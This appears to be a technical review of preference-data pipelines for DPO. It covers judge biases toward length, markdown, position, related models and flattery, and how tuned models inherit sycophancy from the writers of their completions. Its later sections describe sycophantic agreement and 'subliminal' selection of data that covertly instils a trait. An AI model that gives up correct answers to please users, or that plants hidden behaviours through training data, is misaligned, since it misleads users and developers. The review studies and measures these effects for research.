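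The choice depends mostly on which models a developer can use to write the answers. If some are better than the model being trained, and the rejected answers are already clearly worse, the evidence favours improving the chosen answers, especially for chat. Without better models, pairing answers from two weaker models can still help if one is clearly stronger than the other, but the rejected answers should not always come from the model being trained.

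### Changing one part at a time

He and colleagues came closest to measuring how much of a gain comes from labels, pairing and prompts. They started with 14,000 ordinary pairs, which a judge had labelled by comparing answers side by side, and added their improvements one after another, keeping the number of pairs and the training settings the same. The last two columns separate the three benchmarks that use an LLM judge from the two that do not.

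| Training data | All five | With a judge | Without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| Ordinary pairs | 40.4 | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| Judge scores each answer alone | 42.2 | 42.9 | 41.1 |
| Moderate gap | 42.6 | 43.2 | 41.7 |
| High-scoring chosen answers | 44.0 | 45.3 | 41.9 |
| Own answers mixed with outside ones | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| Prompts on which writers score similarly | 45.7 | 47.9 | 42.4 |

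The new labelling method added 1.8 points, the three pairing changes together added 2.5, and the choice of prompts added 1.1. Without the judged benchmarks, all the changes together added only 1.9 points, including 1.2 from the pairing changes. Of the pairing changes, requiring chosen answers to have high scores added the most, which agrees with Pan and colleagues. But that requirement also removes prompts that no model answered well, so part of the gain may come from the change in prompts. He and colleagues added the steps in only one order. They also used the same set of models to write the answers throughout, so the experiment did not measure what newer models would add.

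## How judge bias enters the labels and what reduces it

In the stepwise experiment by He and colleagues, better rating instructions helped mostly on the benchmarks that use an LLM judge. The judge that labelled the data and the judges that scored the result may favour the same features, some of which have little to do with quality. Judge bias is a systematic tendency to favour answers for reasons other than their quality.

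### How a habit flips a label

Suppose answer A deserves 4.2 points out of 5 and answer B deserves 4.0, but B is longer and the judge in effect adds 0.3 points for length. B then scores 4.3 and becomes the chosen answer, although A is better. If A were better by 0.5 points, it would still be chosen. The bias changes the label only when the two answers are close in quality and the worse one has the feature that gets extra points.

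*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested typed decision models, which are mostly language models adapted to return a probability for each option instead of text, by adding irrelevant cues to pairs of answers, such as a claim that most people prefer one of them. Across most of the tests, the cues reversed 30 per cent of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 per cent of those above 0.9. The two exceptions were an emotional tone and an invented citation on the better answer, both of which overturned even confident verdicts.

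Across a dataset, a judge's bias flips labels in a consistent direction. If the longer answer's lead in quality is spread evenly from −1 to +1 point across many pairs, an unbiased judge would choose the longer answer half the time. A judge that adds 0.3 points for length would choose it whenever its lead is above −0.3, which is 65 per cent of the time. Fifteen per cent of the labels would then be wrong, all in favour of the longer answer.

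DPO then amplifies the differences between chosen and rejected answers, as it did with section headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. Here, the tuned model would learn to write longer answers.

### Why more data does not help

Random errors are less harmful. If a judge flipped 15 per cent of the labels at random, the longer answer would still win half the time and the better answer 85 per cent of the time, so the model would get a weaker but still correct signal. Chance could move the longer answer's share about three points away from 50 per cent with 1,000 pairs, but only about 0.3 points with 100,000. With the biased judge, a larger dataset would bring that share closer to 65 per cent, so the model would learn the false preference for length more reliably.

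A developer who knows the rate of random errors can even correct for them. Let $\ell(c,r)$ be the DPO loss for a pair with its label as given, $\ell(r,c)$ the loss with the label reversed, and $\epsilon$ the share of wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for a method called robust DPO:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(c,r) - \epsilon\,\ell(r,c)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

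The average of this formula over right and wrong labels equals the ordinary loss on the right label, because the terms for the reversed label cancel. But the formula assumes that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label. A length bias leaves most labels unchanged and flips nearly all of them on pairs where the answers are close in quality and the worse one is longer, so the terms no longer cancel.

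Experiments with random errors mostly agree with this account. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels were wrong, and performance still followed the same trend as with clean labels, though less tightly. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) adds the theoretical condition that good and bad answers must be well separated. For consistent errors, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model that perfectly fits human raters' labels also fits whatever shift the raters' state introduced.

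A judge's preference for length or bold type gives a reward model a shortcut to learn, but a systematic shift along the grading scale may not, because it need not favour any feature of the answers. This may explain why such shifts did little harm in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). Reward models trained on graded preferences averaged between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent on RewardBench when all the grades shifted systematically, about the same as the 84.3 per cent without errors. Random errors in half the labels lowered the average to 75.7 per cent.

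### Length

Judges seem to prefer long answers mainly because they contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval questions under different instructions, then used a GPT-4 judge to compare the results with GPT-4's ordinary answers. Detailed answers won 65.8 per cent of the comparisons and concise ones 16.0 per cent. Pasting the same answer three times in a row added length but no information, and these answers lost more often than they won, as did answers full of broad, unrelated details.

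Hu and colleagues also measured length bias in tuned models. DPO made the answers of three Tülu 2 models between 39 and 45 per cent longer and raised their AlpacaEval win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. When the team compared each answer with a reference of similar length, the gains shrank to 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Between a sixth and a third of the apparent improvement therefore depended on length.

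Newer judges differ even in the direction of their bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on 50 pairs in which one answer was a lengthened version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. It also tested them on pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation that produces headings, lists and bold type. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so zero means no bias.

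| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Lukassen and colleagues tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and all five marked answers down for padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in 21 judges on one benchmark, but warns against generalising from a single rubric. Strong judges apparently penalise filler, but they may still favour longer answers in ordinary preference data, where the longer answer usually does contain more. A developer therefore has to measure the chosen judge's length bias on the kind of answers it will label.

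Length-controlled scoring, the correction in AlpacaEval 2, adjusts the benchmark scores but leaves the labels unchanged. It needs almost no extra resources, but it can overcorrect. Hu and colleagues had people make the same comparisons as the judge, again with GPT-4's ordinary answers as the baseline.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate from people | From the judge | From the judge, length-controlled |
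|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The uncorrected judge was closer to the human votes than the corrected one in every row. People also like detail, and the correction removes that preference along with the judge's excess. This is a fault if a developer wants to know which answer people would pick, but not if they want to know which is better at equal length. The team's own alternative, which uses GPT-4 reference answers in five length ranges, came within about 1.1 points of the human votes, but it requires a separate set of references for each range.

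Olmo 3 used a simpler rule for its training data and kept only those chat pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. In the example with A and B, suppose the judge's 0.3-point bonus came from 300 extra tokens and grows in proportion to the extra length. Within the limit, the bonus is at most 0.1 points, too little to overturn a lead of 0.2. The rule also discards data, including pairs in which the longer answer won because it was more complete. The chosen answer can still be the longer one in most of the remaining pairs, though by at most 100 tokens. Length-normalised DPO changes how much long answers count in training, but it does not correct a flipped label.

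### Lists, bold type and other formatting

Formatting is now the larger problem for most judges in Soumik's table. To check whether markdown simply makes answers easier to read, he asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57 per cent of the time, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. The difference is large, though the human figure comes from only two annotators.

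Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced formatting bias from the data to the tuned model. They first made pairs of answers that differed in only one formatting feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type in 89.5 per cent of cases, with links in 87.3 per cent, with emojis in 86.8 per cent and with a list in 75.8 per cent.

Next, they removed every pair with bold type or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose lists 51 per cent of the time, close to neutral. They then added pairs in which only the chosen answer had a list. When these made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the reward model chose lists 77.5 per cent of the time. The same share of pairs with bold type raised its preference for bold from 57.5 to 88 per cent. A few hundred examples are therefore enough to teach a reward model a pattern that nothing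 else in the data contradicts.

Finally, they used such reward models to label answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tuned the model on those labels with DPO. The model already used bold type and lists often, and tuning made it use them more, even when the reward model came from the cleaned data. They also trained a different starting model in repeated rounds, each time on labels for new answers it had written. The repeated rounds increased the bias further. After one round with 20,000 prompts, that model was about as biased as one trained on all 60,000 at once.

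When Zhang and colleagues eliminated bold type and lists by removing the affected pairs, they had to delete 57 per cent of the data, and the resulting reward model scored lower in all four categories of RewardBench. They got better results by training the reward model to produce two scores that together had to fit the labels. An extra term in the loss discourages the first score from correlating with the amount of formatting and encourages the second to correlate with it. The developer then keeps only the first score. The preference for bold type fell from 89 to 50.5 per cent and for lists from 92.5 to 53 per cent, with little loss on RewardBench. This method works only if a reward model does the labelling, and only for features that a program can count.

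Having an LLM judge rate several aspects separately may reduce bias, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found weaker formatting biases in UltraFeedback than in data with a single overall verdict, and suspect that its four aspect ratings explain this. But ArmoRM, a reward model that also scores several qualities, showed no preference about lists and chose bold type 98 per cent of the time. In Soumik's tests, a rubric with five criteria changed the judges' agreement with people by between −1.0 and +2.2 points on ordinary conversations. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive, the rubric lowered Llama's score by 8 points. Making a separate call for each aspect also costs more.

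Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lowered the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but adds some text to each call. The Tülu 3 template asks for the rating first, so it loses this benefit. Soumik also recommends putting all answers into the same format before the judge sees them. A short program can strip out markdown with very little computation, though the judge then cannot reward a useful table.

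### The order of the answers

Early LLM judges often favoured an answer because of its position, first or second. This was the best-known bias in 2023, and it has nearly disappeared in strong judges. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts changed when they swapped the two answers than when they repeated the question unchanged. The difference was 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for those from 2026. Cheap judges are still a risk. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small Qwen3-1.7B changed 32 per cent of its verdicts on LLMBar after a swap, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7 per cent.

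Order bias depends on an answer's position, while the other biases depend on its text. If the pipeline shuffles the answers, each has the same chance of being in the favoured position, and the bias becomes random error. If it doesn't, and the same model's answer always comes first, a preference for the first position becomes a preference for that model. Shuffling takes almost no compute, so there is no reason to leave it out.

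Swapping goes further by showing the judge each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts, which doubles the number of calls. In Soumik's tests, it raised agreement with people on ordinary conversations by 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 3 points or less for the other judges. On LLMBar, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because inconsistent verdicts counted as ties and ties were always wrong there. In a preference dataset, a tie would only remove the pair, but Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties in 32.8 per cent of cases. When its prompt also asked for reasoning and ratings on several criteria, ties fell to 12.5 per cent and agreement with people rose by 11.5 points over the simple prompt. Swapping therefore helps mainly when the judge has a good prompt.

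Typed decision models may bring order bias back into the labels. They are attractive for labelling millions of pairs because they cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges, but all eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had an order bias. Averaging a model's probabilities over both orders of a pair removes this bias by construction. It doubles the price, but the model is still far cheaper than an LLM judge.

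### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour answers from itself or from models like it. Soumik found no consistent favouritism of this kind in direct comparisons. A less obvious form arises when a model learns from data that the judge, or a relative of the judge, has written. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this problem its name and distinguished three relations between the model that writes the data and the model that judges the result:

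- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, for example because its developer trained it on the other's answers.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

The experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both writers and judges. Each wrote answers to the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The team then fine-tuned two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They used the base versions because the chat versions might already have learned from one of the writers. The judges then compared the students' answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

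To measure leakage between writers 1 and 2, let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of writer $i$, and $\bar w_i$ the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{11}-\bar w_1}{\bar w_1} + \frac{w_{22}-\bar w_2}{\bar w_2}\right).$$

If each judge gives its own student 60 per cent of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40 per cent, each student's average is 50 per cent and the score is 20 per cent. If both judges give each student the same win rate, the score is zero. The table shows the score averaged over both benchmarks.

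| Writers and judges | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

A score of 23.6 means that, for two equally good students, each judge would give its own student about 62 per cent of the wins. The score measures only how far two judges differ, so GPT-4o and Llama could both favour the same style and still get the near-zero scores in the last row.

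The closer the relation, the stronger the leakage. For GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students, the scores were as follows.

| Relation between writer and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
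| Same family, same series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Same family, older series | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

In the two inheritance rows, the new student was trained only on text from a model that had been trained on the judge's text, and leakage was almost as strong as with direct training. Mixing in other data weakened the leakage in proportion, with no safe threshold.

Li and colleagues also tested DPO, which matters most for regenerated data. The leakage score fell to 5.2 per cent on average, with 7.7 on Arena-Hard and 2.7 on AlpacaEval 2. They attribute the drop to the training method, but the judge's role had changed too. In the DPO test, GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs of existing UltraFeedback answers, so their preferences could reach the student only through the labels. The result is a fair estimate for relabelling, but leakage could be higher in a regenerated dataset, where the judge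 or a related model may also write some of the chosen answers.

Li and colleagues found that judges were about as accurate as random guessing at recognising their students' answers. But a small classifier could tell the answers of three students apart 82.4 per cent of the time, so each student had picked up recognisable patterns. Rewriting the answers in a different style before judging cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, and changing only the format cut it to 9.8 per cent. Leakage was weakest on maths questions, where judging is less subjective.

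To test ways of reducing this bias, they collected human-labelled comparisons in which GPT-4 judged a model that had learned from GPT models against an opponent. GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model 17.8 points more often than it wrongly favoured the opponent. Adding a warning to the prompt didn't help (18.3 points), and step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap only to 15.6. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of human labels reduced it to 7.3, the only large improvement.

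### When the labeller resembles the benchmark's judge

A developer usually tries several ways to make preference data and keeps the one that gives the best benchmark score. If similar judges label the data and score the benchmark, the tuned model learns the labelling judge's biases and scores higher because the benchmark judge shares them. The developer then concludes that the labels are good and uses the same labeller for the next dataset, and no step in this process reveals the error.

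The main labeller of the Tülu 3 data, GPT-4o, is from the same model family as AlpacaEval 2's judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Li and colleagues used this pair for the GPT side of their "same series" test, with GPT-4o as the writer and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The test found average favouritism of 8.9 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. With DPO, favouritism on AlpacaEval 2 was only 2.7 per cent even when the same model did both jobs. Favouritism within a family is therefore far too small to explain gains of almost 30 points on that benchmark, such as those in the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments, where a Qwen model labelled the data.

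Preferences that most judges share are a more likely source of inflated scores. Four of Soumik's five judges, from three different companies, strongly preferred markdown. Using a benchmark judge from another model family is easy and removes the bias specific to one family, but it leaves the shared preferences. Benchmarks with an answer key avoid both kinds of bias, and much of the advantage of regenerated data disappears on them. But they cannot measure whether a reply is pleasant or clear, so for chat the remaining option is to have people judge the replies.

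### Confident false statements

A judge can only penalize errors it detects. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a bias towards concrete details such as numbers, technical terms and references, whether or not they are accurate. Under the Tülu 3 rubric for honesty, a judge that misses the error in a confident answer will rate that answer above a correct but hesitant one.

Current judges resist cruder forms of bias. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), factual errors caused one of the sharpest drops in score. The 2026 judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues penalized answers with invented citations, even when those answers were otherwise better. A model trained on such labels might learn to avoid citing anything. The test doesn't show whether the judges would also penalize answers that cite real sources.

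Errors that the judge shares with other models are harder to remove. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a typed decision model was confidently wrong, and in 82 of them the median verdict of three strong LLM judges was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference labels may be mistaken, since the median verdict and the decision model both contradicted them, but a panel would not have caught the real errors either.

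LLM judges also favour vague and flattering answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them vaguer or more agreeable and compared the verdicts of models and people. Three LLM judges preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, and people about half the time. Judges also preferred vague answers more than people did, perhaps because a vague claim is hard to prove wrong.

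A program is the best remedy for judge bias when it can check the answer. It can compare a final number with the known result, run code against tests or count words, and a confident tone doesn't affect the outcome. Each check takes few resources to run once someone has written it, but most prompts have no answer key. A check on one requirement also doesn't measure anything else about the answer.

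For other prompts, a developer can add pairs that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to make existing answers longer, vaguer, more flattering and so on, and marked the altered versions as rejected. After further training on these pairs, reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5 per cent of test cases, down from 39.4 per cent, and their RewardBench scores stayed about the same. *BiasScope* (2026) applied a similar idea to DPO. Training on the original UltraFeedback pairs could increase a model's errors on RewardBench, and training on a version with added counterexamples reduced them. The developer needs no new human labels, only a list of the biases to counter. But too many counterexamples could teach a model to avoid lists or agreement where they are appropriate.

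### Unstable verdicts and panels of judges

Some verdicts change for no apparent reason. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, mostly with borderline cases. The next table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed for the most consistent model, one in the middle and the least consistent.

| Judge | Identical question repeated | Random characters added to the prompt | Answers or arguments reordered |
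|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.7 | 11.8 | 5.4 |

Lukassen and colleagues found that, on ordinary preference pairs, the 2026 LLM judges changed between 2 and 9 per cent of their verdicts when given the same prompt again. These errors are mostly random and fall on close pairs, so they do less damage than a small but consistent bias towards markdown. The same judges changed their verdicts far more often when someone argued with them, but a labelling pipeline asks for each verdict once and does not argue.

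Disagreement among judges is a sign that a label may be unreliable. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among the nine models was a better predictor of which verdicts would later change than asking one model the same question repeatedly. A developer can drop the pairs on which a panel splits or send them to people. Extra judges multiply the cost of labelling, and dropping split pairs skews the remaining data towards easy comparisons.

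Panels of judges are less effective at improving labels, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 89.6 per cent of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the statistical model in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives only 81.6 per cent, and adding more judges of the same kind would never raise it above about 83 per cent. The panels in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* did not reliably beat their best member.

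Using judges from different model families should at least dilute favouritism towards models from a judge's own family, since each family has only one vote, but it cannot remove a preference that all the judges share. Using a stronger judge is also not enough on its own. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model remained highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases it covers.

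### Checking a sample against people

A shared bias shows up only when the labels are compared with an outside standard, such as a modest sample of human labels. In the example with the length bonus, the judge chose the longer answer in 65 per cent of pairs. If people label 400 of the same pairs and choose the longer answer in about half, the difference is several times larger than chance would produce. At the prices the Skywork-Reward-V2 project paid, this sample costs between $40 and $280. The developer can use the same labels to check whether the judge favours lists, bold type or a particular writer. Rare habits and small subgroups of prompts need larger samples.

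Such a check brings the judge closer to the annotators, but they may be biased too. In human-labelled training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose the answer with a list in 65.5 per cent of the pairs where only one answer had one. If part of that preference is bias, a judge that matches the annotators perfectly will reproduce it.

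## Traits the trained model takes from the models that wrote the data

The tuned model can take on a habit of the models that wrote the completions, even if every label is right and no single pair shows that habit. A sample of human labels therefore cannot reveal this problem, though it can reveal a biased judge. The clearest case is sycophantic agreement, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects to it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues traced this behaviour to the choice of models that wrote the completions.

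### A correct answer under pressure

In the first turn of their test, a model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU. In the second, the user objects in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model switches to a wrong option. The study used the same 1,000 questions for all 49 models, and every model had answered them correctly at first, so a weak model's ignorance does not count as sycophancy.

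None of the 11 objections names another option. The team also tried six that do, such as one claiming that an expert says the answer is definitely B, but left them out of its main figures. The table gives both rates as percentages.

| Model | Objection names no option | Objection names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B before DPO | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| DPO on all of its preference data | 31.6 | 96.7 |
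| DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1 | 97.0 |
| DPO on the fixed-pair data only | 38.1 | 98.7 |
| DPO on the fixed-pair data, labels reversed | 0.6 | 81.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B before DPO | 11.4 | 71.4 |
| DPO on its original judged data | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| DPO on the same prompts with a fixed Qwen pair | 27.0 | 59.7 |

Olmo 3's rate more than doubled at the DPO stage and was 33.0 after the reinforcement learning that followed. Most of the rise comes from the fixed-pair half of the data, where the chosen completion always comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B.

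The Tülu 3 rows are a direct test of regeneration. Training on the original judged data slightly lowered the rate. Blank and colleagues then kept the prompts and had the two Qwen models write new completions. DPO on the new pairs more than doubled the rate.

The second column, where the user named a wrong option, limits what these results show. Olmo 3 almost always gave in even before DPO, so its rate could hardly rise. Tülu 3's rate could have risen, but the fixed pair lowered it to about the same level as the judged data did. The inherited trait therefore concerns how a model responds to a bare objection, which is narrower than a general tendency to please. The test also demands a single letter and leaves the model no space to defend its answer.

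### Why the ratio of the writers' rates matters

Qwen3-32B gives way in only 13.6 per cent of cases, but the model that learned to prefer its completions gives way in 38.1 per cent. Imitation cannot explain this, because the student is almost three times as sycophantic as Qwen3-32B, the more sycophantic of its two teachers. The difference between the teachers can explain it, because of how the DPO loss works.

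1. DPO in effect gives each completion $y$ a reward of $\beta\,m(y)$, the scaled log ratio from its loss.
2. In the ideal result that Pan and colleagues derived, this reward equals $\ln(\pi_c(y)/\pi_r(y))$ plus a constant. With a fixed model pair, $\pi_c$ is simply the stronger writer's distribution and $\pi_r$ the weaker writer's. A completion earns a high reward if the stronger writer is much more likely to produce it.
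3. Now apply that reward to a conversation in which the user objects. Let $s_C$ be the rate at which the writer of the chosen completions gives way, and $s_R$ the rate for the writer of the rejected ones. The reward for giving way is then roughly

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}.$$

4. The reward for standing firm is $\ln\big((1-s_C)/(1-s_R)\big)$, which is close to zero when both writers usually stand firm.

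Qwen3-32B gives way about 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, whose rate is 0.6 per cent, so the reward for giving way is about 3.1 and the reward for standing firm is about −0.1. If $\beta$ were 1 and training reached the ideal solution, a model that started at 12.5 per cent would end near 79 per cent. Real training stops far short of that, but it still pushes the rate up. Swapping the labels would change the reward for giving way to about −3.1 and push the rate down.

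To test the formula, the team had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families write new completions to Olmo 3's fixed-pair prompts, then trained 15 students on completions from different pairs of these models. The log ratio accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' sycophancy rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows eight pairs, including the original one. A student with a rate above 12.5 became more sycophantic during DPO.

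| Writer of chosen completions | Writer of rejected completions | Their rates | Log ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6 and 0.6 | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 6.7 and 0.6 | 2.4 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.9 and 24.2 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4 and 27.1 | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3 and 6.7 | −0.2 | 24.5 |
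| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1 and 46.4 | −0.5 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2 and 44.9 | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 and 13.6 | −3.1 | 0.6 |

The two OLMo 2 models are far more sycophantic than any Qwen3 model, but their students changed much less, as expected if the ratio matters more than the level of sycophancy.

The single figure overstates how secure the fit is. Six of the pairs include Qwen3-0.6B, and those six have the most extreme log ratios, so the fit depends heavily on one unusual model. The pair of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B shows the opposite of the predicted effect. Preferring the 14B model's completions should have made the student slightly less sycophantic, but its sycophancy rate doubled, and preferring the 4B model's completions cut the rate to 6.6.

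Every Qwen or Llama student that learned to prefer the larger writer became more sycophantic, and every one that learned to prefer the smaller writer became less so. Some trait that comes with size could be contributing alongside the writers' sycophancy. Only the OLMo 2 pair, whose larger model is less sycophantic, gives clear evidence that the log ratio predicts better than size. The log ratio looks like a reliable warning when it is large but predicts little when it is small.

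Reversing the labels doesn't solve the problem either. The student with a rate of 0.6 per cent also fell from 56.3 to 39.3 per cent accuracy on MMLU, partly because it more often failed to name an option within the length limit.

The effect also appears with other methods that contrast better and worse completions. When the team trained Olmo 3 on its full preference data, the rate was 31.6 per cent with DPO, 32.4 with APO-Zero, 33.6 with KTO, 39.2 with SimPO, 42.4 with IPO, 44.1 with ORPO and 44.5 with APO-Down. (The APO-Down figure is less reliable because that model often gave no readable answer.) Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen completions alone raised the rate to only 21.3 per cent. Leaving out the rejected completions removes more than half of the rise, but it also removes the contrast that makes preference tuning useful.

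### No example to remove

Step 3 of the derivation has a gap because it applies the learned reward to conversations in which a user objects, and the training data has almost no such conversations. Only 4 per cent of Olmo 3's preference data has more than one turn. The team found just 11 conversations in which a user corrects a fact, and in those, both completions comply with a reasonable request.

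The data does not seem to reward agreement in general. The team had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each completion endorsed the user's own view, without telling it which one was chosen. About 5.9 per cent of chosen completions and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones showed agreement. When exactly one completion endorsed a false belief, it was chosen in only 10.6 per cent of cases, compared with 87.3 per cent when the belief was true. By this measure the labels favour correcting users, yet a student trained on them still gives in to users more often.

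Attempts to find the responsible pairs failed as well. One method, probe-based data attribution, compares the model's internal activations before and after DPO to get a direction for the unwanted behaviour. It then looks for pairs whose chosen and rejected completions differ in that direction. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 pairs had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63 per cent. Here, the sycophancy remained even after the team removed up to 60,000 pairs.

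The rate did rise with the amount of data. Students trained on random subsets of the fixed-pair data had rates of 14.3 per cent with 10,000 pairs, 27.3 per cent with 50,000 and 33.0 per cent with 100,000. Using less data is therefore a partial defence, but it also teaches the model less of what the developer wants, because the model's ability to tell chosen from rejected completions grew along a similar curve.

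### Weak signals that add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a mechanism that could fill the gap. Take an instruction $s$ that describes some behaviour, such as "always answer in Spanish". For a prompt $p$ with chosen completion $y_c$ and rejected completion $y_r$, compute how much the instruction raises the log-probability of each completion, and subtract:

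$$\Delta = \big[\log P(y_c \mid s,p) - \log P(y_c \mid p)\big] - \big[\log P(y_r \mid s,p) - \log P(y_r \mid p)\big].$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that training on the pair pushes the model slightly towards the behaviour, even if the pair's text is unrelated to it. Logit-linear selection keeps the pairs with the highest scores. Models trained on such subsets answered in Spanish although the data contained no Spanish, and the effect carried over to other model families. The proposed explanation is that a language model's log-probabilities are approximately products of two vectors, one for the text and one for the instruction, so many small pushes in the same direction add up.

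Inspecting single pairs would miss this, because the shared push only stands out from random variation when many pairs are added together. As an invented example, suppose each pair pushes the model towards giving way by 0.01 on average, with random variation of about 1 from pair to pair. Over 10,000 pairs, the shared push adds up to 100, and the random part is typically about as large. Over 125,000 pairs, the shared push reaches 1,250 and the random part only about 350.

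Aden-Ali and colleagues selected their subsets on purpose. Nobody selected the pairs in the Olmo 3 data, where the shared influence would come from having the same two models write the completions throughout. If every pair influences the trained model in about the same way, ranking the pairs achieves little, which may be why selection had so little effect when Blank and colleagues tried it on this data. The 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced at most 3 points more sycophancy than random pairs, and removing them did not help. The same procedure worked on an older mix of preference data that did not use a fixed pair of models. But the scores used only the first 20 tokens of each completion, so a better ranking might still find pairs with a larger effect.

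Hidden transfer first attracted wide attention in a different setting. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. They call this subliminal learning. They also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any data moves the student towards the teacher in general.

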